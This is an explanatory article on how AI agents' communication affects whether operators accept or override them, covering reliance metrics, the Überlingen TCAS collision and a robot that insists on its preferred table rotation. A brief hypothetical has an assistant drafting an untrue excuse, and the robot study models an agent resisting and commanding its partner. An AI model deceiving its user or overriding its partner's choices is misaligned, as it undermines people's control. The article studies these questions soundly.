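# How Communication Between AI Agents and Their Operators Affects Whether the Operator Accepts, Rejects or Overrides the Agent

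## When an agent and its operator disagree

An AI agent is a machine that proposes or takes actions towards a goal. Its operator is the person who works with it and is responsible for the outcome. When the two disagree, what the operator does depends partly on what the agent communicates, which may be an alarm, an order, a reason, a counter-proposal, a refusal or a request for permission. Human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines, have run experiments on these disagreements since at least the early 1990s. Some of the machines they study learn from data, while others, such as cockpit collision alarms, are fixed-rule automation, which follows rules its designers wrote in advance.

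*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant program with access to her calendar and email to organise a busy week of work, family and personal commitments. Suppose the assistant proposes cancelling Thursday's budget meeting so that she can attend her son's school concert, but she would have kept the meeting.

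An agent and its operator disagree when, facing the same situation, they would choose different actions or answers. The operator accepts the agent's proposal if she lets it go ahead, whatever she privately thinks of it, and overrides it if she stops it or does something else instead. An operator who accepts the agent when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong shows appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Mirsky and colleagues make appropriate reliance the aim of design and explicitly reject maximum acceptance as the aim.

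### Facts, plans, priorities and values

A paper in a November 2026 report distinguishes disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values, and argues that these need different responses. The report is by the AAMAS community, the researchers who work on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

The calendar dispute could be any of them. Perhaps the assistant proposed cancelling the meeting because an email described it as optional, and the user knows that the sender corrected this by phone. In that case they disagree about a fact, and the response is inquiry, where somebody checks the fact, rather than persuasion.

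The assistant and the user may also share the goal of getting her to the concert and the budget approved, but disagree about how to reach it. The assistant would cancel the meeting, while she would send a deputy. Competing plans call for deliberation, in which the parties compare each plan against their shared goal. Similarly, an air traffic controller and an advisory tool can both detect that two aircraft are converging but choose different ones to turn.

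Disagreements about priorities are harder to resolve, because an assistant often has to consider other people's interests as well as its user's. For example, a colleague may need the budget settled this week while the user's family wants her at a school concert. Mirsky and colleagues write that conflicting interests may require negotiation, in which either side can question, amend or counter a proposal before they settle it. An assistant that instead replies with more facts about when the concert starts is treating a disagreement about priorities as one about facts.

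Disagreements about values are harder to handle because no inquiry will show who is correct. For example, the assistant might draft an untrue excuse for missing the meeting, and the user might refuse to send it. Mirsky and colleagues would keep such a difference visible rather than force a consensus, since a single merged recommendation can hide whose priorities won. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Experimenters can measure appropriate reliance only when they can tell whether the advice was right, so most of their evidence concerns factual questions and plans whose results someone can score.

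An agent and its operator can also come to disagree after they have agreed. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement on a single output is not enough when agents plan and act over long periods, because plans and priorities shift during the work. For example, a user may approve a schedule on Monday and find by Wednesday that the assistant has rebuilt it because a train was cancelled.

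### The agent's moves and the final say

An agent that disagrees with its operator can respond in several ways. It can give a signal, which is a short cue without reasons, such as a chime or a confidence figure. It can issue a command, explain the reasons for what it proposes or does, negotiate, or refuse to carry out an instruction. It can also ask for information or approval and wait. Mirsky and colleagues add simply acting, interrupting, and handing control back, which involve little or no talk.

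Chimes, explanations and negotiation differ in what they let the operator do next. A chime gets her attention, but she has to find out why it sounded. An explanation gives her something to check if she has time, and negotiation lets her change the agent's proposal without rejecting it outright. Any of these can come with more or less transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning, confidence and expected results the agent shows.

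More communication is not always better. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make operators more likely to accept a recommendation without identifying its real basis. Coding agents ask for approval before running a command, but these requests wear people down when they come too often and achieve little if the person lacks the context or expertise to judge them.

In experiments, the human nearly always has the final say. Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* and found that a common human role, in 18 of them, was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. The AI advised in 32 experiments and managed others in two. None involved negotiation, which Hughes and Habli define narrowly as parties in conflict seeking agreement. This literature therefore mostly covers AI that advises a human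 decision-maker, and it offers little evidence on how operators behave when an agent bargains.

Engineers describe how authority is divided between a person and a machine in levels of automation. A well-known scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine deciding and acting alone. The middle levels matter most for disagreements. At one, the machine acts only if the operator approves; at the next, it acts unless she vetoes the action in time. If she doesn't respond, the machine acts only at the second of these levels. Mirsky and colleagues note that authority can also vary by stage, across gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent may be free to search the calendar on its own but not to send the email.

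The authority to override an AI system can exist on paper but not in practice. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day they assembled from real nurses' experiences. She works a shift she had asked not to work, after a week in which she could find nobody on staff able to override the AI scheduling system. Even when clinicians do have the authority, using it can carry a risk. In California, professional judgment stayed with the clinician, but on September 30, 2026 the governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill that dealt with protection for clinicians who override decision-support software, as Azra Bihorac recounts in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

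### Counting acceptance

"Agreement fraction" is researchers' term for the share of an assistant's proposals that the user approves. If a user approved 90% of the proposals, we can't tell from that figure whether she deferred to the assistant a great deal or it kept proposing what she would have done anyway.

The usual remedy is to ask for two answers. The participant decides alone, sees the agent's advice, then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20. It yields the switch fraction, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

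Switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the agent's answer ÷ decisions in which the two first disagreed

This measures acceptance only when the operator and agent disagree, but it ignores whether switching was a good idea. Judging that requires splitting the disagreements by who was right, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does. Switching corrects an error when the operator was initially wrong and the agent is right, but it is overreliance when the operator was initially right and the agent is wrong. In these disagreements, *a* is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The literature calls *a* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *b*, the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, "relative self-reliance".

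An older convention counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. This makes it poorly suited to studying communication, because in those cases the agent didn't change the person's mind.

The two-step procedure also has problems. Field researchers can't ask a pilot to write down a first answer during an emergency, so they have to work from interventions and response times. Committing to an answer may also change how people see the advice that follows. Holland, Perry and Neyedli suspect this happened in their experiment (*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 2024). 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used novices, who had no professional stake in the outcome.

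### Why a trust questionnaire cannot stand in

Trust is an attitude, and it is only weakly linked to whether people accept what the agent does. Asking them whether they trust the agent is therefore a poor substitute for observing their behaviour, although it would be much easier.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled published correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, meaning how often they used it or went along with it. The weighted average was 0.15 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The average combines noisy results, with individual correlations ranging from −0.23 to 0.71 and the highest coming from a study with six participants. Even so, 0.15 is far too low for trust ratings to substitute for a measure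 of dependence. A later journal review, Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

Some sources do not separate trust from acceptance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a reference guide for experimenters, treats compliance, reliance and the rate of interventions as behavioural measures of trust, and notes that they disrupt the task very little. These measures are convenient, but researchers cannot test whether trust causes acceptance if they define acceptance as trust.

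Holland and colleagues tracked both trust and switching as an automated aid's reliability changed. Participants judged whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares, split 51 to 49, with advice from the aid. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust ratings collected every ten trials showed no reliable change in either group, but switching drifted upwards in one group and downwards in the other. The evidence is modest because the two switching trends differed clearly from each other but neither was statistically significant alone.

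*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker gap between stated trust and behaviour. One group of students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model, a program trained to converse in ordinary text. The model argued for the wrong answer every time, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, about which they felt unsure, they still adopted the model's answer 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%, so the model's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation, the students rated it 2.5 out of 7. A model that had always been right was rated 4.1, and students adopted its final answer 95% of the time. For a model that had been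 right half the time, the figures were 3.9 and 80%. The ratings ranked the three models correctly, but they would not have led anyone to expect that students would adopt the worst model's answer more often than not.

The gap between trust and reliance can have mundane causes. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, even though they openly doubted its competence. The AI scored higher on what the study calls social affordances, and students faced social barriers to approaching an expert.

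Even if trust did predict acceptance perfectly, the questionnaire would not measure whether operators rely on the agent appropriately. It gives one score for the agent as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on telling the agent's good advice from its bad.

### What more acceptance does to accuracy

A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Take a task with two possible answers. The operator alone is right 75% of the time, the agent 85%, and their errors are independent, so a case that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Out of 10,000 cases:

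- both are right in 6,375 (0.75 × 0.85);
- only the agent is right in 2,125 (0.25 × 0.85);
- only the operator is right in 1,125 (0.75 × 0.15);
- both are wrong in 375 (0.25 × 0.15).

The agent and operator disagree in 3,250 cases, or 32.5%, and the agent is right in about 65% of those. This is lower than its overall accuracy of 85% because disagreements exclude the cases where both are right, which make up most of the agent's successes. The operator's disagreement is some evidence that the agent is wrong.

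If the operator keeps her answer whenever the two agree, the team's accuracy is

Team accuracy = 0.6375 + 0.2125*a* + 0.1125(1 − *b*)

The table shows the result for several values of *a* and *b*, both for this agent and for one that is right only 65% of the time. For the weaker agent, the formula becomes 0.4875 + 0.1625*a* + 0.2625(1 − *b*).

| Right advice accepted (*a*) | Wrong advice accepted (*b*) | Team accuracy, agent right 85% | Team accuracy, agent right 65% |
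|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | about 89% | about 80% |

In the first four rows, the operator accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. If *p* is her accuracy, *q* is the agent's and *x* is that common rate, the formula for the team's accuracy simplifies to *p* + *x*(*q* − *p*). As *x* rises, the team's accuracy moves from the operator's toward the agent's, so it can never exceed that of the better of the two. When acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the team's accuracy rises from 80% to 83% with the better agent and falls from 70% to 67% with the worse one.

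The last row does not fall on the line. The operator still accepts 80% of right advice but only 30% of wrong advice, and the team's accuracy reaches about 89%, better than either member alone. She also accepts less advice overall, about 63% in disagreements with the better agent, compared with 80% in the third row. An experimenter who counted only acceptances would therefore conclude that the result was worse. Even the agent that is less accurate than its operator becomes useful, raising her accuracy from 75% to about 80%.

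So a message can raise acceptance in two different ways, and real interfaces often do it in the less useful way, by making people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. Between two versions of the interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of right advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. These rates are similar to *a* and *b* but not identical, because they cover all trials and not only disagreements.

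People and machines often get the same hard cases wrong, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. If their accuracies stay at 75% and 85% but both are wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3.75%, they disagree in only 20% of cases. An operator who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would then be right in 90% of cases, down from about 96%, because communication between them can't correct a case that both got wrong.

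### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats all errors alike, and operators usually shouldn't. Let *F* be the cost of following wrong advice and *O* the cost of overriding right advice, and let *P* be the chance that the agent is right in the disagreement at hand. Following the agent has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*F*. Overriding it has an expected cost of *PO*. Following is cheaper when (1 − *P*)*F* < *PO*, which rearranges to

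*P* > *F* / (*F* + *O*)

If following bad advice and overriding good advice are equally harmful, the operator should follow the agent's advice when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If following bad advice is nine times as harmful, that threshold rises to 90%. If overriding good advice is nine times as harmful, as with an alarm that is easy to obey but disastrous to ignore, the threshold falls to 10%.

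The relevant *P* is how often the agent is right when it and the operator disagree, not how often it is right overall. For the agent that is right 85% of the time overall, *P* is about 65%. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as overriding right advice, the threshold is about 67%, so an operator who knows nothing more about the case should override the agent in every disagreement, even though the agent is more accurate than the operator. With errors weighted this way, raising indiscriminate acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the team slightly worse off, even though it raises accuracy from 80% to 83%.

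The operator can also check before she decides. A check that settled the matter would spare her the expected loss from the better choice she could make without it, which here is about 0.65 times the loss from wrongly overriding good advice. The check is worth making if the time and effort it takes matter less to her than that loss. In the calendar case it might be one phone call, but in a cockpit there may be no time to check.

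## Collision warnings that tell pilots to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, and they have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre. TCAS gives no reasons, and the crew has no time to look for any. The system is automation that follows fixed rules. It works independently of the air traffic controllers who normally keep aircraft apart, so a crew can receive contradictory instructions from TCAS and a controller.

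### From a warning to an order

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, bearing, closing speed and vertical speed, and updates the time left until the closest approach every second. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the thresholds for flight above about 20,000 feet. TCAS issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. If the predicted vertical gap is still too small at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory.

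A traffic advisory is what this report calls a signal. A synthetic voice says "traffic, traffic", and the display shows the other aircraft as a yellow circle with its relative height. An arrow is added if that aircraft is climbing or descending. The crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but should not manoeuvre on this warning alone.

A resolution advisory is a command. The circle becomes a red square and the voice calls, for example, "climb, climb". On the dial that shows vertical speed, a green arc marks the required climb of 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute, and everything below it turns red. The pilot switches off the autopilot and brings the needle into the green. If that climb will not be enough, the voice calls "increase climb", the green arc moves up to 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilot's expected reaction time falls to 2.5 seconds. The sequence ends with "clear of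 conflict".

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate over the transponder link so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The first computer to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the second takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The crews take no part in this exchange, and each hears only its own order. Flying against a resolution advisory is therefore more dangerous than ignoring it, because the other aircraft is probably moving in the same direction.

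### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two planes died. The planes had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under a single controller in Zurich. The table is based on the BFU's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
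|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot begins to descend | "Descend, descend"; the pilot complies | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | Acknowledges and keeps descending | | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent"; the pilot complies | |
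| 21:35:19 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb"; the descent continues | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. He had practised resolution advisories in a simulator, most recently the week before, and nobody had given him a conflicting instruction. His compliance is therefore weak evidence of how he would have handled one. His simulator exercises had not covered conflicting instructions either.

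The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. They had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and knew it was at their height, so an instruction to descend because of crossing traffic made sense to them. The pilot was already pushing the nose down when the TCAS voice called "climb". The copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but then the controller repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. When the second TCAS order came, only the copilot remarked on it.

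The BFU could not establish why the instructor decided as he did, but it suggested three possible reasons. He may have had high expectations of controllers, he may have doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, and he may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite order. His airline's manual was little help, because it prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory but also described correctly following controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding collisions. The airline's pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, without simulator practice, and the airline had no record of any of them receiving an advisory in flight. The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the investigators think the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the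 controller had not spoken first.

Each party lacked a fact that another had. TCAS had no input from the controller's radio, so it told a crew to climb just after the controller had told them to descend. The controller did not know about either resolution advisory, because no automatic link carried them to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent became visible on it only eight seconds before impact. By then he had turned to a late arrival at another airport, on a second screen and frequency. The Boeing's report of its descent was hard to understand, partly because both its pilots had started speaking at once, and it overlapped with a call from the late arrival. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew reacted to it. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height or path in the dark, and the controller had wrongly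 told them that the traffic was to their right.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the original TCAS orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart. The controller's plan was late, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

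TCAS could already reverse its orders when a crew flew the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft never met this condition because they descended almost level with each other. Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS before the accident, and Eurocontrol's simulation showed that it would have reversed the orders in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new order.

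### Deciding in advance whom to obey

In 2002 the rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation standards agency, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mostly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, but it did not legally bind either airline.

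Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever a controller says before, during or after them. ICAO's procedures now require this. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, summarises the duty as following the advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported a resolution advisory. That rule already existed in 2002, but it works only if the controller hears the report.

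There are two arguments for taking away the pilot's discretion. The first, made by the BFU, is that a pilot has no better basis for a decision in those seconds than TCAS provides. The second is that the two crews' manoeuvres depend on each other, so a crew that overrides its half also defeats the other's. This can happen even when a crew reasons well about its own aircraft, if the other crew reasons differently. With a fixed rule, both crews know what to do without having to talk to each other.

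Crews under pressure may not apply a rule. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on a serious incident in which one crew followed its advisories at first but then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

### How often crews comply

Aircraft now transmit their resolution advisories to ground radar, so researchers can compare each advisory with the aircraft's response. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for Eurocontrol in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using 12 months of data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours, about one for every 7,000 hours, so most pilots get very little real experience of them. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory.

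In the study's best-known result, crews correctly followed only 38% of the advisories lasting at least eight seconds and flew the opposite way in 34%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), repeats both figures and calls the trend alarming.

The 34% is misleading because it comes from a strict method based on an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order, without accounting for what the aircraft was doing beforehand. For example, a crew climbing at 2,500 feet per minute might be ordered to level off. They have five seconds to react, and the recommended gentle pull or push changes vertical speed by just under 1,500 feet per minute over the next three seconds. Even if the crew did everything right, the aircraft would still be climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute when its speed was measured.

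In a later edition, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for reaction time and initial speed and counts a response as opposite only if the crew changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. With this method, the share of advisories counted as followed rose to 55%, and the share counted as flown the opposite way fell to 1%. The table shows the results of both methods at eight seconds.

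| Order | Number | Followed (strict) | Opposite (strict) | Followed (with allowance) | Opposite (with allowance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | under 1% |

When pilots fail to comply, they usually do too little and only rarely do the opposite of what the warning says. By the more generous method, 31% of all responses were in the right direction but too weak, and another 9% showed no detectable response. Responses are worst for orders to climb or descend, and slow reactions don't explain this. Of the 35 crews that had not responded to a climb order after eight seconds, 13 were clear of the conflict four seconds later. Of the other 22, 20 still had not responded and two were moving the wrong way.

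Crews in level flight were especially unlikely to comply. Of the 38 that were ordered to climb or descend, two complied fully and 24 made no measurable response. Crews already climbing or descending in the ordered direction complied in nearly 40% of cases. It seems easier to get a pilot to continue a climb or descent than to start one, although the encounters may also have differed in other ways.

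The radar data do not show why crews failed to comply, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate. One common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss. American guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, allowed crews to disregard an advisory if they had definitely sighted the aircraft that triggered it and could assure separation. Sightings should be more common at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. But by the strict method, crews above 29,000 feet followed only four of 28 climb orders, so sightings can't be the whole explanation.

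Another reason is that the crew often has information that TCAS lacks. About two-thirds of the advisories were orders to level off, typically issued when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond it. TCAS projects the current path and predicts a collision, but the pilots know that they are about to level off anyway. The order therefore looks to them like a false alarm, and it may well be one. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a widely held view that pilots often delay responding until they reach the assigned altitude.

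It is still right to obey even when the crew is almost sure that the order is unnecessary, because levelling off early does little harm, while ignoring a necessary order can kill everyone on both aircraft. Crews also sometimes misjudge when they will level off, which is one of the errors TCAS is designed to catch.

It is harder to say how much the poor compliance reduces safety. In close encounters where crews were ordered to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when crews followed the order (four cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they responded in the opposite direction (two cases). According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol cautioned that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety had suffered.

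### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

The TCAS version in use at Überlingen had an order that confused crews, though it played no part in that accident. To make an aircraft climb or descend more slowly, the voice called "adjust vertical speed, adjust", without specifying which way to adjust. The BFU's list of spoken advisories gives the same words for climbing aircraft, for descending aircraft, and for easing off once an earlier manoeuvre had worked. The pilot had to read the direction and the new limit (2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet per minute) from the coloured arcs on the dial. Some crews did the opposite of what was intended and climbed or descended faster towards the other aircraft.

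Version 7.1, which is now mandatory in Europe, replaced this with "level off, level off". Pilots now hear the action they should take, which is always to bring their vertical speed to zero. Version 7.1 also made it easier for TCAS to reverse its orders when one crew flies the wrong way.

The radar study found one opposite response among 759 orders to level off when counted by the more generous method. This is consistent with the new wording having cured the misreading, but nobody had measured the old wording in the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Under the strict method, the new wording would appear to have failed badly, because 315 of the 348 opposite responses were to level-off orders.

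Even with this wording, crews don't always comply fully. They responded to 28% of level-off orders in the right direction but too weakly. A clearer phrase can prevent misunderstanding, but it gives a pilot who understands the order and thinks it unnecessary no new reason to obey.

### Training, automatic responses and ACAS X

TCAS could in principle give a short reason, such as that the other aircraft is descending. But pilots have five seconds to act, so they are better off learning the general reason in training. They then know that an instruction to climb means the other crew is probably descending. The Tupolev's instructor may not have known this. A later section covers an experiment that compared commands with reasons.

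Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration but complied fully in only 68% of runs. They found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. This fits the idea that pilots struggle less with seeing the traffic than with knowing what to do and doing it promptly.

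The *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a study of pilots, reports that training includes the more demanding orders only about 30% of the time. These orders send an aircraft through the other's altitude and probably look the most wrong from the cockpit. About 5% of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The other 95% or so reported some, so recent training alone does not ensure compliance.

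Another approach is to let the aircraft carry out the order. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilots' displays. It also offers one that prevents some unnecessary advisories as an aircraft nears its assigned altitude. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilot has to act only to veto the order, so a pilot who hesitates complies by default. Pritchett and Fleming found that full compliance rose with automatic responses, but the percentage of compliance fell greatly for orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

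TCAS applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, whose development the US Federal Aviation Administration has led, looks up its orders in a table computed in advance. To create the table, engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the chance that pilots respond late or not at all. They assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and reversals, and a computer worked out which order has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. ACAS X can also use the satellite-navigation positions that aircraft broadcast, but it does not learn during a flight.

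The airliner version of ACAS X keeps the same spoken orders and cockpit displays as TCAS, so a crew that disagrees with an order gets no more explanation than before. ACAS X is meant to reduce both unnecessary alerts and collisions. Fewer unnecessary alerts might make pilots more willing to obey the remaining orders, but would also give them even less practice responding to them.

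## A robot that tells its partner what to do or says why

TCAS gives commands without reasons because pilots have no time to weigh them, but two partners carrying a table can stop and talk. If one is a robot and they disagree about which way to turn, the robot can give a command, explain itself, or keep pushing its own way and wait. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues compared a silent robot with two that could speak, and the one that gave commands changed the most people's minds. Their extended version, published in 2018, adds an experiment that makes the command's advantage look much smaller.

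### Two ways to turn a table

In the task, a person and HERB, a mobile robot that can grip and carry objects, move a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. The experimenters treated facing the door as better because the robot's forward-facing sensor can then detect the exit. People new to the robot don't know this. The experimenters also encouraged them to choose the worse position by telling them that the table started at a slight angle, which made that position look closer.

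Participants worked online and clicked a button to choose whether to turn the table clockwise or counterclockwise. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed still.

The robot began by turning towards the better position. If the participant kept turning the other way, the robot's next move depended on its policy, the rule that selects its actions. There were three:

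- Under the action-only policy, the robot stayed silent and either kept turning its own way or gave in.
- Under the command policy, it could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise."
- Under the statement policy, it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the command as telling people how to act and the statement as telling them why the robot acts as it does, though the statement gives no reason for turning clockwise. It is closer to a confidence figure put into words than to an explanation. The experimenters wrote these sentences by hand, whereas some later systems generate explanations from a robot's planning model.

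### Estimating whether a partner will switch

If a partner will never change direction, the robot should give in quickly, because resisting only wastes time. If she would change after a little resistance, resisting is worthwhile. The robot starts without knowing which kind of partner it has, so its software estimates two numbers:

- **Adaptability, α,** is the chance that she switches to the robot's direction after the robot has acted differently from her.
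- **Compliance, *c*,** is the chance that she switches after a verbal command.

Both run from 0 (she never switches) to 1 (she switches at once), and the model assumes that neither changes during the task. The model uses two numbers because people may respond differently to speech and to movement.

The robot's belief about α is a set of probabilities, one for each possible value. After each disagreement, the software updates them with Bayes' rule:

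New belief in a value of α ∝ old belief × chance that a person with that α would have acted as the partner did

A partner with adaptability α refuses to switch with probability 1 − α. After a refusal, the software therefore multiplies the probability it assigns to each value of α by 1 − α, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this update for five values that start out equally likely.

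| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | about 0.17 |

One refusal rules out a partner who always switches, and it halves the mean. A second refusal has a smaller effect because the model already predicts a refusal by then. The update for *c* works the same way but uses responses to commands.

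The statement "I think I know the best way" doesn't ask for any particular action, so Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed in their model that it would raise α itself. To measure by how much, they had people do the task twice, first with a silent robot and then with one that opened with the statement. Most people became fully adaptable in the second round, but some who had resisted in the first still did.

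The robot also has to judge what counts as switching. In a pilot study reported in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), an earlier version of the model assumed that people respond only to the robot's most recent move. In 23% of cases the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians who step aside the same way. When the person went back to her original direction, the software wrongly counted this as following the robot. A model that tracked the last three moves described people's behaviour better.

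### When to insist, speak or yield

The planner assigns a reward of 20 to the better table position and 15 to the worse one, and multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each turn of delay. The calculation below simplifies this by assuming that the table reaches its final position as soon as the robot and its partner agree.

If the robot yields now, it earns 15. If it insists for one more turn, the partner switches with probability α and the reward is 20. Otherwise the robot yields a turn later and earns 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Insisting is better when

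20α + 13.5(1 − α) > 15

which means that α must exceed about 0.23. When α is uncertain, its mean takes its place. After one refusal the mean is 0.25, so the robot should insist once more, though only just (15.1 against 15). After two refusals the mean is 0.17 and insisting is worth about 14.6, so the robot should yield.

A robot that can speak can also tell its partner what to do. Suppose that giving a command takes up a turn. If the partner obeys, the reward is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If she refuses and the robot then yields, the reward is 0.81 × 15, or about 12.2. Giving a command is better than yielding immediately if the mean of *c* is above about 0.49. When Nikolaidis and colleagues collected data to set the robot's starting beliefs, most people obeyed a command immediately, so a command was usually worth trying on someone who had ignored the robot's movements.

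The real planner starts from those measured frequencies instead of treating all values as equally likely. It also allows for the several turns needed to rotate the table and compares whole sequences of moves. In simulation, it behaves similarly. With a stubborn partner, the robot resists, then gives a command, and yields if she ignores that too.

### What happens after the robot gives in

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested a robot that never yielded, so the task could end only with the table in the better position. Participants rated it less trustworthy than one that yielded to stubborn partners, and some thought its designers had done a poor job. These reactions are the main argument for letting the robot accept a worse result.

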